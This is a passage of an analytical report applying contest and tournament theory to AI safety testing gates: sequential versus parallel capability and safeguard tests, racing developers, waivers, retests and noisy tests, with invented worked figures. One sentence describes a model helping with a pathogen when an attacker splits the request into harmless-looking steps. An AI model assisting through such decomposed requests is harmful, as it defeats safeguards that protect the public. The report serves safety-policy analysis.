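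The designer of the gates can avoid this by making limited release temporary. If a model that fails the second gate also loses its early customers, passing that gate is worth the full 1 again. The same choice arises with inventions. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) analyses a policy of granting patents for intermediate research results in a two-stage race.

### A rival in the race

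When there is a rival, the value of continuing depends on who is ahead. The classic treatment, Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), combined the luck involved in research with the way competitors react to each other during a race, which earlier models had mostly treated separately. In one version, described in *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (2025), two firms compete for a patent over a series of rounds, and spending more in a round improves a firm's odds of winning that round. Harris and Vickers found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort increases as the gap narrows.

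A small contest between two firms shows why. The first to win two rounds gets a prize of 1, and each firm's chance of winning a round equals its share of their combined spending in that round. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general solution for a single round, and applying it backwards from the last round yields these figures.

| Rounds won | Spending by each firm |
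|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0.16 and 0.16 |
| 1–0 | 0.14 by the leader, 0.05 by the follower |
| 1–1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

At 1–0, the leader can win the whole prize in the next round. The follower can only draw level, which is worth 0.25 to it after subtracting the effort it would put into the deciding round. The follower therefore has a third as much at stake as the leader and puts in a third as much effort. This is the discouragement effect, in which a competitor reduces its effort once it is so far behind that it is unlikely to win. The leader also reduces its effort because it faces little resistance. In *Dynamic Contests and the Discouragement Effect*, Konrad (2012) identified the same pattern in races, tugs-of-war and elimination contests.

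Competition also changes how firms spread effort over the stages. The lone developer always did less at the earlier gate, but these two firms spend more in the first round than in the second, because an early win by one discourages the other. A firm's position is worth 0.67 after winning the first round and only 0.02 after losing it. A race can therefore restore some of the early effort that a sequence of gates removes. Once one firm is clearly ahead, the lone developer may again be the better guide. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), an older paper by the same economists, Harris and Vickers, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behavior only in the first stage, if at all.

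Small prizes along the way keep the follower interested. If winning a round also earns a prize of 0.1, the follower's spending at 1–0 rises from 0.05 to 0.08 and the leader's from 0.14 to 0.18. Deng and colleagues list intermediate prizes among the remedies proposed in earlier research. They find that in a tug-of-war, where a firm has to get a certain number of rounds ahead to win, discouragement persists however distant the finish is. It almost disappears if the leader still has reason to push for victory and the follower always has a good chance of reversing the lead, for example because the contest may randomly restart from zero. For AI developers, this suggests that discouragement should be weak if each new generation of models gives everyone a fresh start, and strong if the first company to use a model internally gets a head start on the next one.

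In some models, a small lead has a much sharper effect. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower drops out unless it has a chance of jumping ahead, even if it is almost as likely to win as the leader. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that is not far behind stays in because it can take a risky step that might close the gap. As the outcome of that step becomes less variable, the model approaches one in which a slight lead ends the race.

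The pattern in Harris and Vickers's 1987 paper isn't universal either. In a 2004 model by Hörner, firms invest most when they are far ahead, to secure their lead, or well behind, to stop the rival from pulling further ahead.

### When the follower can pass the gates too

Two developers can both pass the same gate, whereas in a contest of rounds one firm's win is the other's loss. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir) models a setting closer to the developers' situation. Two competitors must each complete stage A and then stage B, and the first to finish B wins the final award. Progress depends partly on luck, and effort costs a constant amount c per unit of time. A competitor working at full effort completes stage A at rate λ and stage B at rate μ.

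Suppose effort costs 1 a month, stage A takes five months on average (λ = 0.2), stage B takes ten (μ = 0.1), and future money is worth as much as present money. A firm that has reached stage B expects to spend 10 to finish it, so it continues if the final award is at least 10. A firm still at stage A after its rival has reached stage B continues only if the award is at least 20. With an award of 20, catching up is worth 5 to the firm, because it would then have an even chance of winning the award, worth 10, and would expect to spend 5 before one of them wins. Its chance of catching up in a given month is about 20 per cent, so the expected return on a month's work is about 1, which matches the cost. If the award is between 10 and 20, the firm that is behind drops out and the leader continues alone.

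Whoever pays for the awards therefore has to trade a higher probability of getting the innovation against getting it sooner, as Bimpikis and colleagues put it. Suppose a sponsor has 25 to split between an award for being first through stage A and one for stage B, and nobody knows whether stage A is possible. If the sponsor puts 15 on stage A and 10 on stage B, both firms keep trying at stage A until they think the chance that it is possible has fallen to 33 per cent, but the follower quits once the other gets through. If the sponsor puts 5 on stage A and 20 on stage B, both firms give up earlier, at 43 per cent, but if one of them completes stage A first, they both race to the end.

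An AI developer's rewards come mostly from customers, so no sponsor can divide them this neatly. The closest equivalent is the income a regulator allows developers to earn from a limited release. A generous allowance would keep developers working to pass the first gate, but the follower's interest in the second gate would depend on how much it could still gain by passing.

### Which work a discouraged follower cuts

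These contest models include only one kind of effort, but developers put effort into at least two kinds of work. If "effort" means safety work to get through a gate, a close race is good for safety, and a discouraged follower does too little safety work. If it means capability work, a close race leads both developers to push ahead, possibly at the expense of safety.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing for a dangerous military technology and treats capability and safety work separately. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race without gates, but the better performer does not always win. States drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close. When they learn they are far apart, they compete less, as in Harris and Vickers's race, and this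 makes the race less dangerous.

Other evidence suggests that a race can be dangerous when a competitor is behind but close enough to catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of rival states, a follower that is far behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, while a fairly capable and very hostile follower cuts corners. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* were also more inclined to choose Unsafe when they were behind. None of these races had a gate that could stop a competitor for cutting corners.

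A firm gate changes the follower's choice, because a fast model that fails earns nothing. The table adds a rival to the second gate from the worked example, where the developer chooses its chance of passing. It shows how that choice depends on the developer's chance of being first if it passes. Coming second is worth nothing in one column, as in most patent races, and 0.6 in the other, which is more realistic for companies that sell competing products. These figures are also invented.

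| Chance of being first | Second place worth 0 | Second place worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The follower does less safety work in both columns, but discouragement is severe only when the winner takes everything. When the gate is firm, a follower that expects to fail also cuts its capability work, because getting faster helps only a developer that will pass.

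This holds for safety work that costs money. Safety work that takes time also lowers the chance of being first, so a developer level with its rival may cut it while spending freely on the rest. If the follower thinks it can get a waiver, the gate no longer links the two kinds of work, and cutting safety work becomes attractive again.

### Gates that reveal whether a project can succeed

*Designing Dynamic Contests* models a contest in which the competitors may be attempting something impossible. When one completes stage A, the other learns that it is behind, which discourages it, and that stage A can be done, which encourages it. Bimpikis and colleagues call these the competition effect and the encouragement effect.

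The stronger effect can depend on the value of the prize. In *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, Dosis and Muthoo (2019) analyse a two-stage race in which the winner takes everything and the firms see each other's results. When one firm reaches the second stage, the follower leaves if the product's value is relatively low, but stays if it is high enough for the good news to outweigh the bad. The leader would prefer to be alone, so the value of leading drops suddenly once the product is valuable enough to keep the follower in. Reducing the product's value from just above that point to just below it can therefore make firms try for longer at the first stage. Their real-world example is superconductivity. When Bednorz and Müller reported in 1986 that a ceramic material was superconducting at a temperature that had seemed impossible, other physicists concluded that more such materials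 could exist and rushed to find them.

A rival would learn less than that from seeing a developer pass a safety gate. It would learn that some model can pass, but not which safeguards worked, and its own model may have a different weakness.

A developer also learns about its project by taking a gate. In another invented example, a project has an even chance of being sound. A sound project passes the first gate 90 per cent of the time and an unsound one 45 per cent of the time, but only a sound project can pass the second gate. Preparing for the second gate costs 0.4 and success is worth 1. Without the first gate, the developer would go ahead, with an expected gain of 0.10. Passing the first gate raises the chance that the project is sound to 67 per cent and failing lowers it to 15 per cent, so the developer continues only after a pass. Its expected gain is then 0.18, before subtracting the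 cost of the first gate. An early gate that helps predict the result of a later one can therefore be worth taking voluntarily.

*Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (Wolf, 2018) studies a two-stage project of unknown quality in which the funder cannot see whether the worker is slacking. The sooner the worker finishes the first stage, the more likely the project is to be good. A worker who slacks and finishes late therefore makes the funder too pessimistic, and the funder then offers a larger bonus for finishing the second stage because success looks less likely. To prevent this, the best contract gives a larger reward for finishing the first stage early, mainly as a longer deadline for the second. The reward for finishing later is smaller, and more of it is in cash. A funder who can find another worker pays and replaces one who finishes the first stage too late.

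In *Experimentation in Organizations* (Moroni, 2014), the funder usually prefers to reward early success with better terms later instead of cash. In Wolf's model, unlike Moroni's, passing the first stage gives information about whether the second is feasible. Better terms later also make delay more tempting in Wolf's model.

A developer's managers and its safety team could be in a similar position. Managers who judge the remaining work by how long the first gate took may give a slow team a bigger budget for the second, which rewards the delay. The problem should be smaller between competing developers than in Wolf's model, which includes no rival, because a developer that stalls on purpose loses ground to its competitors.

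### What a review halfway can add

The gates so far have stopped models or provided information. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) isolates another reason to check someone's work before the end. In the paper, an employer sees only a noisy measure of a worker's output, not the worker's effort, and can pay at most a fixed amount M. If M is large, the best plan is to wait until the end and pay for a good final result. If M is small, the employer can't motivate the worker enough with money alone, and the prospect of continuing on good terms becomes a second incentive. An interim review can then bring about high effort that a final review alone cannot.

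The best use of the review sorts workers into at most four groups. The worst performers leave with nothing. The next group continues but faces a hard final standard, and the group above it continues with an easier one. In some cases, the best performers receive all of M immediately and do no more work.

The limit on pay fits safety gates well, since an evaluator can offer a developer nothing better than permission to release. The most generous treatment, excusing an excellent employee from the second half of the job, is a poor fit. It saves effort in employment, but excusing a developer from the safeguards test because its model did well on the capabilities test would leave a danger unchecked. Easier final standards have the same drawback. In *Midterm Review*, the first result matters only as evidence of past effort and has no bearing on what the second half of the work will be like. To use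 this idea safely, an evaluator would have to reward a good first result with something other than a lower pass mark, such as an earlier date for the second test.

A later review is more reliable because it measures more accumulated work, but it leaves less future work to offer as a reward. Halving the noise relative to the effect of effort takes four times as long. In this model, a review right at the start is always harmful because it shows almost nothing. At the very end, the evaluator has nothing left to offer or withhold, which is one reason the last gate is hard to enforce.

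### The pull of the last gate

In the worked example, a developer that fails a gate may consider a waiver. A waiver at the first gate is worth 0.60, because the developer must still pay 0.30 for the second gate's safety work and has an 11 per cent chance of failing there. A waiver at the second gate is worth 1, because no safety work or gates remain. If going ahead with a failed model would cost the developer 0.8 in liability and lost trust, it accepts a failure at the first gate but uses a waiver at the second.

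This is rational for the developer. By the second result it has spent 0.44 on safety work, plus the cost of training the model, but it can't recover that money whether or not it releases. The waiver would still be worth 1 if it had spent ten times as much. Past spending is also irrelevant to the last-stage rule in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, under which a firm continues if the award is at least the expected cost of finishing. Managers who count past spending anyway will find it even harder to stop.

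Failure at the second gate is easier to accept if the developer may redo its safety work and try again. It expects 0.60 from trying again, so a waiver is worth only 0.40 more. But a second attempt takes time. If a rival would release first and reduce the value of general release to 0.6, trying again is worth 0.28, and the advantage of a waiver rises to 0.72.

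## Gates passed at the same time, and how the two orders compare

With parallel gates, a developer has to settle how much safety work to do for each test before it knows either result.

### The two-gate example in parallel

The terms of the example stay the same. General release is worth 1, a chance p of passing a gate costs 1.25p³/3 in safety work, and both gates are accurate. This time the developer picks its two chances together, to make the following as large as possible:

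p₁p₂ − 1.25p₁³/3 − 1.25p₂³/3

A small increase in p₁ brings in p₂ per unit, since a pass at the first gate is worth something only if the model also passes the second. The increase costs 1.25p₁² per unit. The developer stops where the two are equal, and the same holds at the other gate with the roles reversed:

p₂ = 1.25p₁² and p₁ = 1.25p₂²

Apart from doing no work at all, the only solution is p = 1/1.25 = 0.80 at both gates.

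| | Sequential gates | Parallel gates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the first gate | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Chance of passing the second gate | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Passes both | 62% | 64% |
| Expected cost of safety work | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Expected gain | 0.27 | 0.21 |

All these figures are new calculations from invented costs and are not based on a published model. A developer with no rival and no deadline prefers to run the gates in sequence. If it runs them in parallel, it pays for the second gate even when the AI model fails the first, and the slightly higher chance of release does not make up for the extra cost.

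Running the gates in parallel stops developers from neglecting the early gate, because neither gate comes first. Work at one gate is worth more when the developer is likely to pass the other. The developer's best choice at one gate is 0.63 if it has a 50 per cent chance of passing the other, and 0.89 if it is certain to pass the other.

The same link can also reduce safety work. If work for the second gate becomes twice as expensive, the developer cuts its chance of passing that gate from 0.80 to 0.50, and its chance of passing the first from 0.80 to 0.63, even though nothing about the first gate has changed. When the gates are passed in sequence, a more expensive second gate still reduces work at the first, but a more expensive first gate doesn't affect work at the second, because a developer that reaches the second has already paid for the first.

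When one gate is twice as expensive as the other, a developer that takes them in sequence does better by starting with the expensive one. Its expected gain is 0.19 instead of 0.16, and 44 per cent of models pass both gates instead of 37 per cent. Most failures then come before the developer has paid for the cheaper gate. If the developer took the gates at the same time, 32 per cent of models would pass both.

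With accurate gates and no waivers, the order affects only how many models get through and at what cost. Waivers change that. In a sequence, most failures happen at the first gate, where a waiver is worth only 0.60 to the developer. In parallel, every result arrives when only the release is left, so a waiver that clears the way is worth the full 1. If going ahead with a failed model costs the developer 0.8, as in the earlier example, it would waive a failure at the second of two sequential gates, which affects 7 per cent of models. In parallel it would also waive a failure at either gate when the model passed the other, and 32 per cent of models are in that position. (Both figures assume that the developer chose its safety work without counting on a waiver, which is generous to the developer.)

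### When waiting for the first result costs too much

Sequential gates take longer than parallel ones, and in a race the delay can reduce the value of general release. The developer then earns less from a model that passes, and it does less safety work at both gates because passing is worth less. If the delay reduces the value of release by about 11 per cent, the developer's expected gain from sequential gates falls to 0.21, the same as from parallel gates. If the reduction is larger, the developer prefers parallel gates.

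A close rival can easily make a delay reduce the value of release by that much. Suppose the rival has a 5 per cent chance of finishing in any given week, and sequential gates take four weeks longer than parallel ones. The rival's chance of finishing in those four weeks is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. If coming second is worth nothing, the delay reduces the expected value of release by 18.5 per cent, and the developer's expected payoff is 0.17 with sequential gates and 0.21 with parallel gates. Under the sequence, its chance of passing falls to 0.59 at the first gate and 0.81 at the second, so only 48 per cent of models pass both. In such a race, a regulator that requires sequential gates gets less safety work for the first gate than it would with parallel gates, and hardly more for the second.

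The result depends heavily on what second place is worth. If a developer still earns 0.6 for coming second, it loses only 7.4 per cent from the same four weeks, and the sequence is better again. It would accept about six extra weeks before preferring parallel gates, compared with a little over two when the winner takes everything. An ordinary release probably leaves room for a second developer, while internal use of a model that speeds up research on its successor may be closer to a winner-takes-all race.

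As a middle option, a developer can start preparing for the second gate before the first result arrives and accept that some of the money may be wasted, much as vaccine makers have done with overlapping trials.

### What the first result teaches

The developer must weigh the loss from delay against what it learns by waiting. In the earlier example of a project with an even chance of being sound, the developer paid 0.4 to prepare for the second gate only after passing the first, and expected to gain 0.18. With parallel gates it would pay the 0.4 in every case, for a 45 per cent chance of release, and would expect to gain only 0.05. Parallel gates would be the better choice only if delay reduced the value of release by more than 29 per cent. The 11 per cent threshold in the two-gate example is therefore a low estimate wherever the result of the first test helps predict the result of the second.

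An AI developer's first test can often determine how strong the safeguards have to be, so a developer that takes both tests at once must guess. If it guesses too low, it fails the safeguards test and has to start again. Guessing too high wastes the developer's resources on protection the policy did not require, but harms no one else. The first test can also reveal specific dangers, for example that a model helps with a pathogen only when an attacker splits the request into harmless-looking steps. The safeguards team can then work on that weakness instead of dividing its effort among many.

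### Contests of several battles

So far this report has treated the rival only as a weekly risk. In contest theory, rivals can react to each other, and economists have compared contests with sequential battles to contests with simultaneous ones.

Fu, Lu and Pan (2015), in *Team Contests with Multiple Pairwise Battles*, study two teams with an odd number of players each. Every player meets one opponent in one battle, and the team that wins most of the battles takes the prize. They find that expected total effort does not depend on the order of the battles, whether the battles take place at the same time, or whether players learn the earlier results.

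A best-of-three contest between equal teams shows why. After team A wins the first battle, its second player gets the whole prize of 1 by winning, or an even chance at it, worth 0.5, by losing. The opponent gets that same even chance by winning and 0 by losing, so each player has 0.5 at stake. They are equally motivated because the effort of the third battle falls to someone else, so the discouragement effect does not arise.

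Who pays for the later battles affects total effort. Under the earlier rule, a side's chance of winning a battle equals its share of the spending on that battle. By a new calculation using this rule, two equal teams spend 0.75 in total on a best-of-three contest, whether the battles take place together or in sequence. Two individuals who pay for everything themselves also spend 0.75 if the battles take place together, but only 0.64 in sequence. Fu and colleagues cite a similar earlier finding by Klumpp and Polborn that sequential elections between two candidates reduce campaign spending.

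Total effort includes that of the losing team, whose project may never go into use. Barbieri and Serena (2024), in *Winner's Effort in Multi-Battle Team Contests*, therefore count only the winning team's effort. They find that, in the same kind of contest, the effect of the order depends on how much luck is involved and whether the teams are equally strong.

| | Equal teams | Unequal teams |
|---|---|---|
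| Enough luck that the smaller effort often wins a battle | Order makes no difference | Winner's effort is highest with all battles at once and lowest in full sequence |
| No luck, so the larger effort always wins | Winner's effort is highest in full sequence and lowest with all battles at once | Neither extreme gives the highest or the lowest |

In their best-of-three example with luck, team A's effort costs half as much as team B's, so A wins each battle two times in three. When all three battles take place together, each A player puts in 8 and each B player 4. If the first battle comes before the others and A wins it, the remaining players reduce their effort to 6 and 3, because B is unlikely to recover. If B wins it, they raise their effort to 12 and 6. A's remaining players still average 8, but when A takes the prize, it has usually won the first battle and they have put in only 6. The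 winning team's expected total effort is therefore 20.3 when the first battle comes before the others, compared with 20.9 when all three take place together.

Without luck, players choose their efforts partly at random, since a predictable player would be easy to outbid, and the loser of a battle has put in less effort than the winner. When the battles take place together, the winning team may include someone who lost with a small effort. When they take place one after another, the third battle happens only as a tie-break, and whoever wins it also wins the contest. With equal teams, switching from simultaneous to sequential battles raises the winner's expected effort from 0.875 to 0.917. With unequal teams and no luck, the winner's expected effort is highest when two battles take place together, followed by a tie-break if necessary.

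In these examples, the order changes the winner's effort by 3 to 5 per cent, which is small compared with the effect of a few weeks' delay. The results also apply only partly to safety gates, because an error at a gate does not give the rival a win the way bad luck in a battle does.

The majority rule matters more, because it reverses how strength at one stage affects the value of effort at another. In a best-of-three contest with all battles at once, a battle decides the outcome only if the other two are split. That happens 32 per cent of the time for a team with an 80 per cent chance of winning each of the other battles, and 50 per cent of the time for a team with even chances. Strength in the other battles therefore makes effort in this one less valuable, whereas strength at the other gates makes effort more valuable when a model has to pass every gate, as the two-gate example showed.

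The remaining difference is who pays for the work, and a developer could change that by giving each gate its own team and budget. If each team wants general release as much as the company does but ignores what the other team spends, the second team in the sequential example still chooses 0.89. The first team now values a pass at 0.89 instead of 0.60, because it ignores the cost of the second gate, and it chooses 0.85 instead of 0.69. The share of models that pass both gates rises from 62 to 76 per cent, while the company's expected gain falls only from 0.27 to 0.25. When the gates are passed in parallel, separate budgets change nothing. Protecting the budget for the first gate may therefore do more for safety work than changing the order of the gates.

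Other research uses "sequential" to describe contestants who move one after another. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, finds that total effort rises when later contestants can see earlier efforts. Five contestants moving in sequence put in more total effort than 24 moving at the same time. This result concerns what rivals can see of each other, so it does not apply to the order in which one model takes its tests.

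### Passing one test at a time

The examples have assumed that work for one gate does not affect the other. In practice, a change that helps a model at one gate can hurt it at the other. If the gates come in sequence, a developer can then pass both without ever having a model that could pass them at the same time.

Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, give the example of a central bank that sets minimum liquidity and leverage ratios. If the liquidity test comes first, a bank can buy liquid assets before it, then sell them to improve its leverage ratio for the second test. This does not work when both tests take place at the same time.

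The same could happen with a model. Suppose making it pass tests X and Y together costs 10. Adjusting it to pass X alone costs 3, and then adjusting it to pass Y costs another 4 but undoes the first adjustment. If release is worth 8, the developer would not attempt parallel gates. With sequential gates, the developer would pass both for 7 and release a model that no longer passes X. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) analyses this kind of zigzag and shows that some candidates have the budget to pass two tests in sequence but not together.

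Qiu and Shan find that the best order depends on how candidates prepare. Their examiner's first priority is to let no unqualified candidate through, and the second is to pass as many qualified candidates as possible.

If candidates really improve, the examiner should give both tests at the same time and set each pass mark at the true standard. Candidates must then meet both criteria at once, so everyone who passes is qualified. Under mild conditions, giving the tests in an undisclosed random order works equally well, because candidates then do best by being ready for both.

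If candidates improve only their results, the best design is a fixed sequence with pass marks above the true standard. The higher marks are needed to keep out unqualified candidates who dress up their results, but some qualified candidates then have to dress up their results too in order to pass. A fixed sequence makes this easier because they can prepare for one test at a time. Qiu and Shan also correct a flaw in the proof of this comparison in *Sequential Strategic Screening*.

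These two cases match two kinds of safety work, making a model less dangerous and improving its test result. An evaluator who trusts that developers are doing the first kind should prefer parallel gates. For the second kind, the recommended fixed sequence with higher pass marks is harder to use, because the evaluator must know how much it costs a developer to improve a score without improving the model to decide how far to raise the marks. A fixed sequence is easier for everyone to pass, including developers of unsafe models, so if the marks are too low, it lets more of those models through than parallel gates would. An evaluator who is unsure which kind of work a developer is doing therefore has good reason to require that the model pass both tests at the same time. The theoretical model behind this comparison assumes a single candidate who is in no hurry and tests that make no mistakes.

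### Repairs and retests

A developer can undo an earlier pass without meaning to. If it retrains a model to resist attackers before the safeguards test, it releases a different version from the one that passed the capabilities test. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models fine-tuned to sound warm, which shows how much a change with a harmless purpose can affect safety.

If the work for the second gate in the sequential example has a one-in-five chance of undoing the first pass, and nobody repeats the first test, 62 per cent of models still reach general release. But a fifth of those, or 12 per cent of all the models that started, would now fail the first gate.

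A retest of the final version stops those models. It also lowers the value of passing the second gate to 0.80 for the developer, because the retest may still block the model. The developer then reduces its chance of passing from 0.69 to 0.58 at the first gate and from 0.89 to 0.80 at the second. Only 37 per cent of models reach release, and the expected gain falls from 0.27 to 0.17, which is less than parallel gates would give. These figures assume a single retest with no second attempt, so they overstate the loss for a developer that can repair the model again.

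Parallel gates avoid outdated passes only if the model passes both tests at the first attempt. If it fails one and the developer repairs it, its pass on the other no longer applies to the current version. Under either order, protecting the public requires every pass to apply to the same final version. How burdensome this is depends largely on how long a retest takes, so shortened benchmarks are useful here. However, a retest catches only what the test can measure, and the warm models would have passed the same benchmarks again.

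### Several versions of a model

A developer may submit more than one version, and the order in which an evaluator considers them can affect how much work goes into each. The closest research is on academic conferences, where one author often submits several papers. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su, 2023) compares parallel and sequential review. In parallel review, reviewers judge every paper separately. In sequential review, the author ranks the papers, and a lower-ranked paper is reviewed only if those above it did well enough.

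Sequential review provably gives authors at least as strong an incentive as parallel review does to write good papers instead of more papers. In its simplest form, the conference reviews a paper only if it has accepted the one ranked above it. As an invented example, suppose that a strong paper has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance and a weak one 40 per cent, and that each acceptance is worth 1 to an author who already has one of each. Under parallel review, a second strong paper adds 0.8 and a second weak one adds 0.4, so the strong paper is worth twice as much. Under sequential review, they add 0.58 and 0.13, so the strong paper is worth four and a half times as much. The second weak paper adds so little because it gets a review only if both papers above it are accepted.

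An evaluator could apply this result to a developer that submits many versions of a model, hoping one will pass by luck. The developer would have to name its safest version first, and if that version failed, the round would end. The result does not apply to one model at two gates, because a failure at either gate already blocks the release.

Two practical ideas from the same work do apply to safety gates. Zhang and colleagues point out that a conference can avoid the delay by reviewing all the papers at once and making only the decisions in sequence, though some reviews then go unused. They also suggest a two-phase compromise, in which most papers first get a few reviews and only those that survive get the full number. Safety gates could similarly start with short versions of both tests at the same time, followed by the full versions for models that pass. That would give a developer an early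 warning about both gates without the full delay of a sequence.

### Testing before the model is finished

A developer can also save time by testing a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, while training continues. However, the results may not apply to the final model.

That risk differs between the two tests. Further training and better tools usually make a model more capable, so a dangerous capability found in an early checkpoint will probably still be there at the end, but a reassuring result may soon be out of date. An early safeguards test may reveal little either way, because it depends on refusals and filters that developers often add late. It therefore makes sense to start the capabilities test early, act on a failure at once, and treat a pass as provisional.

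Retesting the final version would not necessarily remove the developer's reason to start early. If the retest overturned one early pass in ten, it would reduce the value of release by about 10 per cent, which is less than the 18.5 per cent lost to a four-week delay in the winner-takes-all race. Without a retest, the developer saves the same four weeks, and one early pass in ten is wrong.

The best order for the developer and the best order for safety often differ, as the table shows.

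| Condition | Better for the developer | Better for safety |
|---|---|---|
| No close rival, and the second gate is expensive to prepare for | Sequential | Little difference if the gates are accurate |
| A close rival, and second place is worth little | Parallel | Parallel, because delay reduces safety work |
| The first result shows how strong the safeguards must be | Sequential | Sequential, if the developer acts on the result |
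| Managers can grant a waiver | Little difference | Sequential, because fewer failures come at the very end |
| Work for the second gate can undo the first pass | Sequential without a retest | Parallel, or sequential with a retest of the final version |
| The developer can improve its score without improving the model | Sequential | Sequential if the pass marks are high enough, otherwise parallel |
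| Early checkpoints are available for testing | Parallel with further training | An early capabilities test, with a retest of the final version |

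## How errors in the tests change investment

A developer facing an accurate test works on safety until its model reaches the pass mark and then stops. If the test is noisy, a model slightly above the mark can fail and one well below it can pass, so the developer has to consider how much a little more safety work would improve its chance of passing.

### The incentive at a noisy gate

Suppose a model's true safety is s, the pass mark is m, and passing is worth V to the developer. The test result is s plus a random error, and the model passes if the result is at least m. Raising s by a tiny amount ε changes the outcome only if the model would otherwise have missed the mark by less than ε. The chance of that is ε × f(m − s), where f is the density of the noise, a measure of how often errors of about that size occur. So:

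gain per unit of extra safety = V × f(m − s)

With normal (bell-shaped) noise and a standard deviation of 1, the density is 0.40 at the mark and 0.05 two units away from it. Doubling the standard deviation halves the density at the mark to 0.20 but raises the density two units away to 0.12. The extra noise therefore weakens the incentive for a developer whose model is within about 1.4 units of the mark and strengthens it for one whose model is farther away. At any given distance, the incentive is strongest when the standard deviation equals that distance.

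The developer's choice also depends on cost. In an invented example, the pass mark is 2 and a safety level of s costs s²/2. The table shows the safety level the developer chooses, with its chance of passing in brackets. Release is worth 10 in one column and 3 in the other. The lower value might apply to a developer that expects to come second.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Release worth 10 | Release worth 3 |
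|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate) | 2.0 (100%) | 2.0 (100%) |
| 0.5 | 2.7 (93%) | 0.0 (0%) |
| 1 | 2.8 (80%) | 0.3 (4%) |
| 2 | 2.0 (50%) | 0.4 (22%) |
| 4 | 1.0 (40%) | 0.3 (33%) |

When release is worth 10, moderate noise in the tests leads the developer to make the model safer than the pass mark requires, as a margin against bad luck. When the noise has a standard deviation of 4, luck matters so much that extra safety work hardly changes the odds of passing. The developer then stops at half the required safety, and the model still gets a false pass 40 per cent of the time.

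When release is worth only 3, even a little noise in the test ends nearly all the safety work. Passing an accurate gate costs this developer 2, so the work is worthwhile. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a model exactly at the passing mark passes only half the time. Its expected return is then 1.5, which is less than the cost of 2, and adding a safe margin would cost more than the release is worth. More noise brings back a little effort, but mostly it gives the developer a chance of passing by luck.

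The same moderately noisy test can make a leader more careful and a follower less careful. A regulator who sees only the leader's models would conclude that the test was working well.

### Luck in the race itself

The outcome of a race also depends partly on luck, which affects how hard the competitors try. In *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) study identical players who each choose an effort level. Each player's result is effort plus a random error, and prizes go by rank. They show that a higher variance, the usual measure of spread, does not always make players try less, contrary to a common assumption.

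The table compares three kinds of noise, all with errors between −1 and 1. For each, it shows the gain from a little more effort when the winner's prize is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Shape of the noise | Variance | Two players | Four players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors are the most common | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| All errors are equally common | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Large errors are the most common | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

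Test errors have three times the variance when large errors are the most common as they do when small errors are. Yet two developers try equally hard in both cases, and four try harder when large errors are the most common. With two developers, extra effort decides the winner only when their errors are nearly equal. This happens equally often in both cases, because large errors cluster at the two extremes while small errors cluster in the middle. With more developers, the winner usually needs a very favorable error, so effort depends on how tightly the most favorable errors cluster. They cluster more tightly when large errors are the most common.

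The dispersive order is the measure that works. Under it, one kind of noise is more dispersed than another if any two of its percentiles are at least as far apart as the same two percentiles of the other, and some are farther apart. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that more dispersed noise lowers effort for any number of players and any set of prizes, and that no weaker condition guarantees this. Doubling every error meets the condition, but replacing many small errors with a few large ones may not.

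The result requires equal players. If one player has a big enough head start, increasing normally distributed noise raises both players' effort, for the same reason that it helps a developer far from a pass mark. The result also requires enough noise to keep everyone in the contest. Drugov and Ryvkin cite work by Morgan, Tumlinson and Vardy in which total effort peaks at the smallest amount of noise at which all the players still take part.

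When luck affects which AI developer finishes first, capability work brings a smaller return, so developers give up less by being cautious. A wide spread of capabilities had this effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race without safety gates. Noise at a safety gate instead reduces the return on safety work for a developer near the passing mark. A regulator would therefore generally prefer that luck influence who finishes first but not who passes the gate.

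The distribution of luck also affects how total effort changes when rivals join. In *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020), total effort rises with the number of players if luck is normally distributed and the cost of effort is quadratic. It can fall when luck has heavy tails, meaning that a rare, enormous stroke of luck often decides the winner. The value of inventions tends to be heavy-tailed. If the value of AI breakthroughs is too, an extra developer could reduce total effort. This prediction has little evidence behind it, because the one experiment Ryvkin and Drugov know of that varied the distribution of luck used only light-tailed distributions.

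### Where to set the mark in a race

*Tournaments with Reserve Performance* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2022) adds a pass mark to this kind of contest, so a player must both rank high enough and reach a minimum result to win a prize. The organiser wants the players to try as hard as possible and does not mind if nobody wins.

The best mark depends on the distribution of the noise. If that distribution is log-concave, as the normal distribution is, the mark should equal the modal performance, which is the result players most often achieve in equilibrium. The whole prize should go to the winner. The mark works like an extra competitor, and a player's effort is most likely to change the outcome against a competitor with a typical result.

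A high pass mark can motivate players less than no mark. With two players, normally distributed noise and a prize of 1, the marginal gain from effort is 0.28 without a mark. A mark at the typical result raises the gain to 0.34, but a mark one standard deviation above the typical result lowers it to 0.23, and a mark two standard deviations above lowers it to 0.05.

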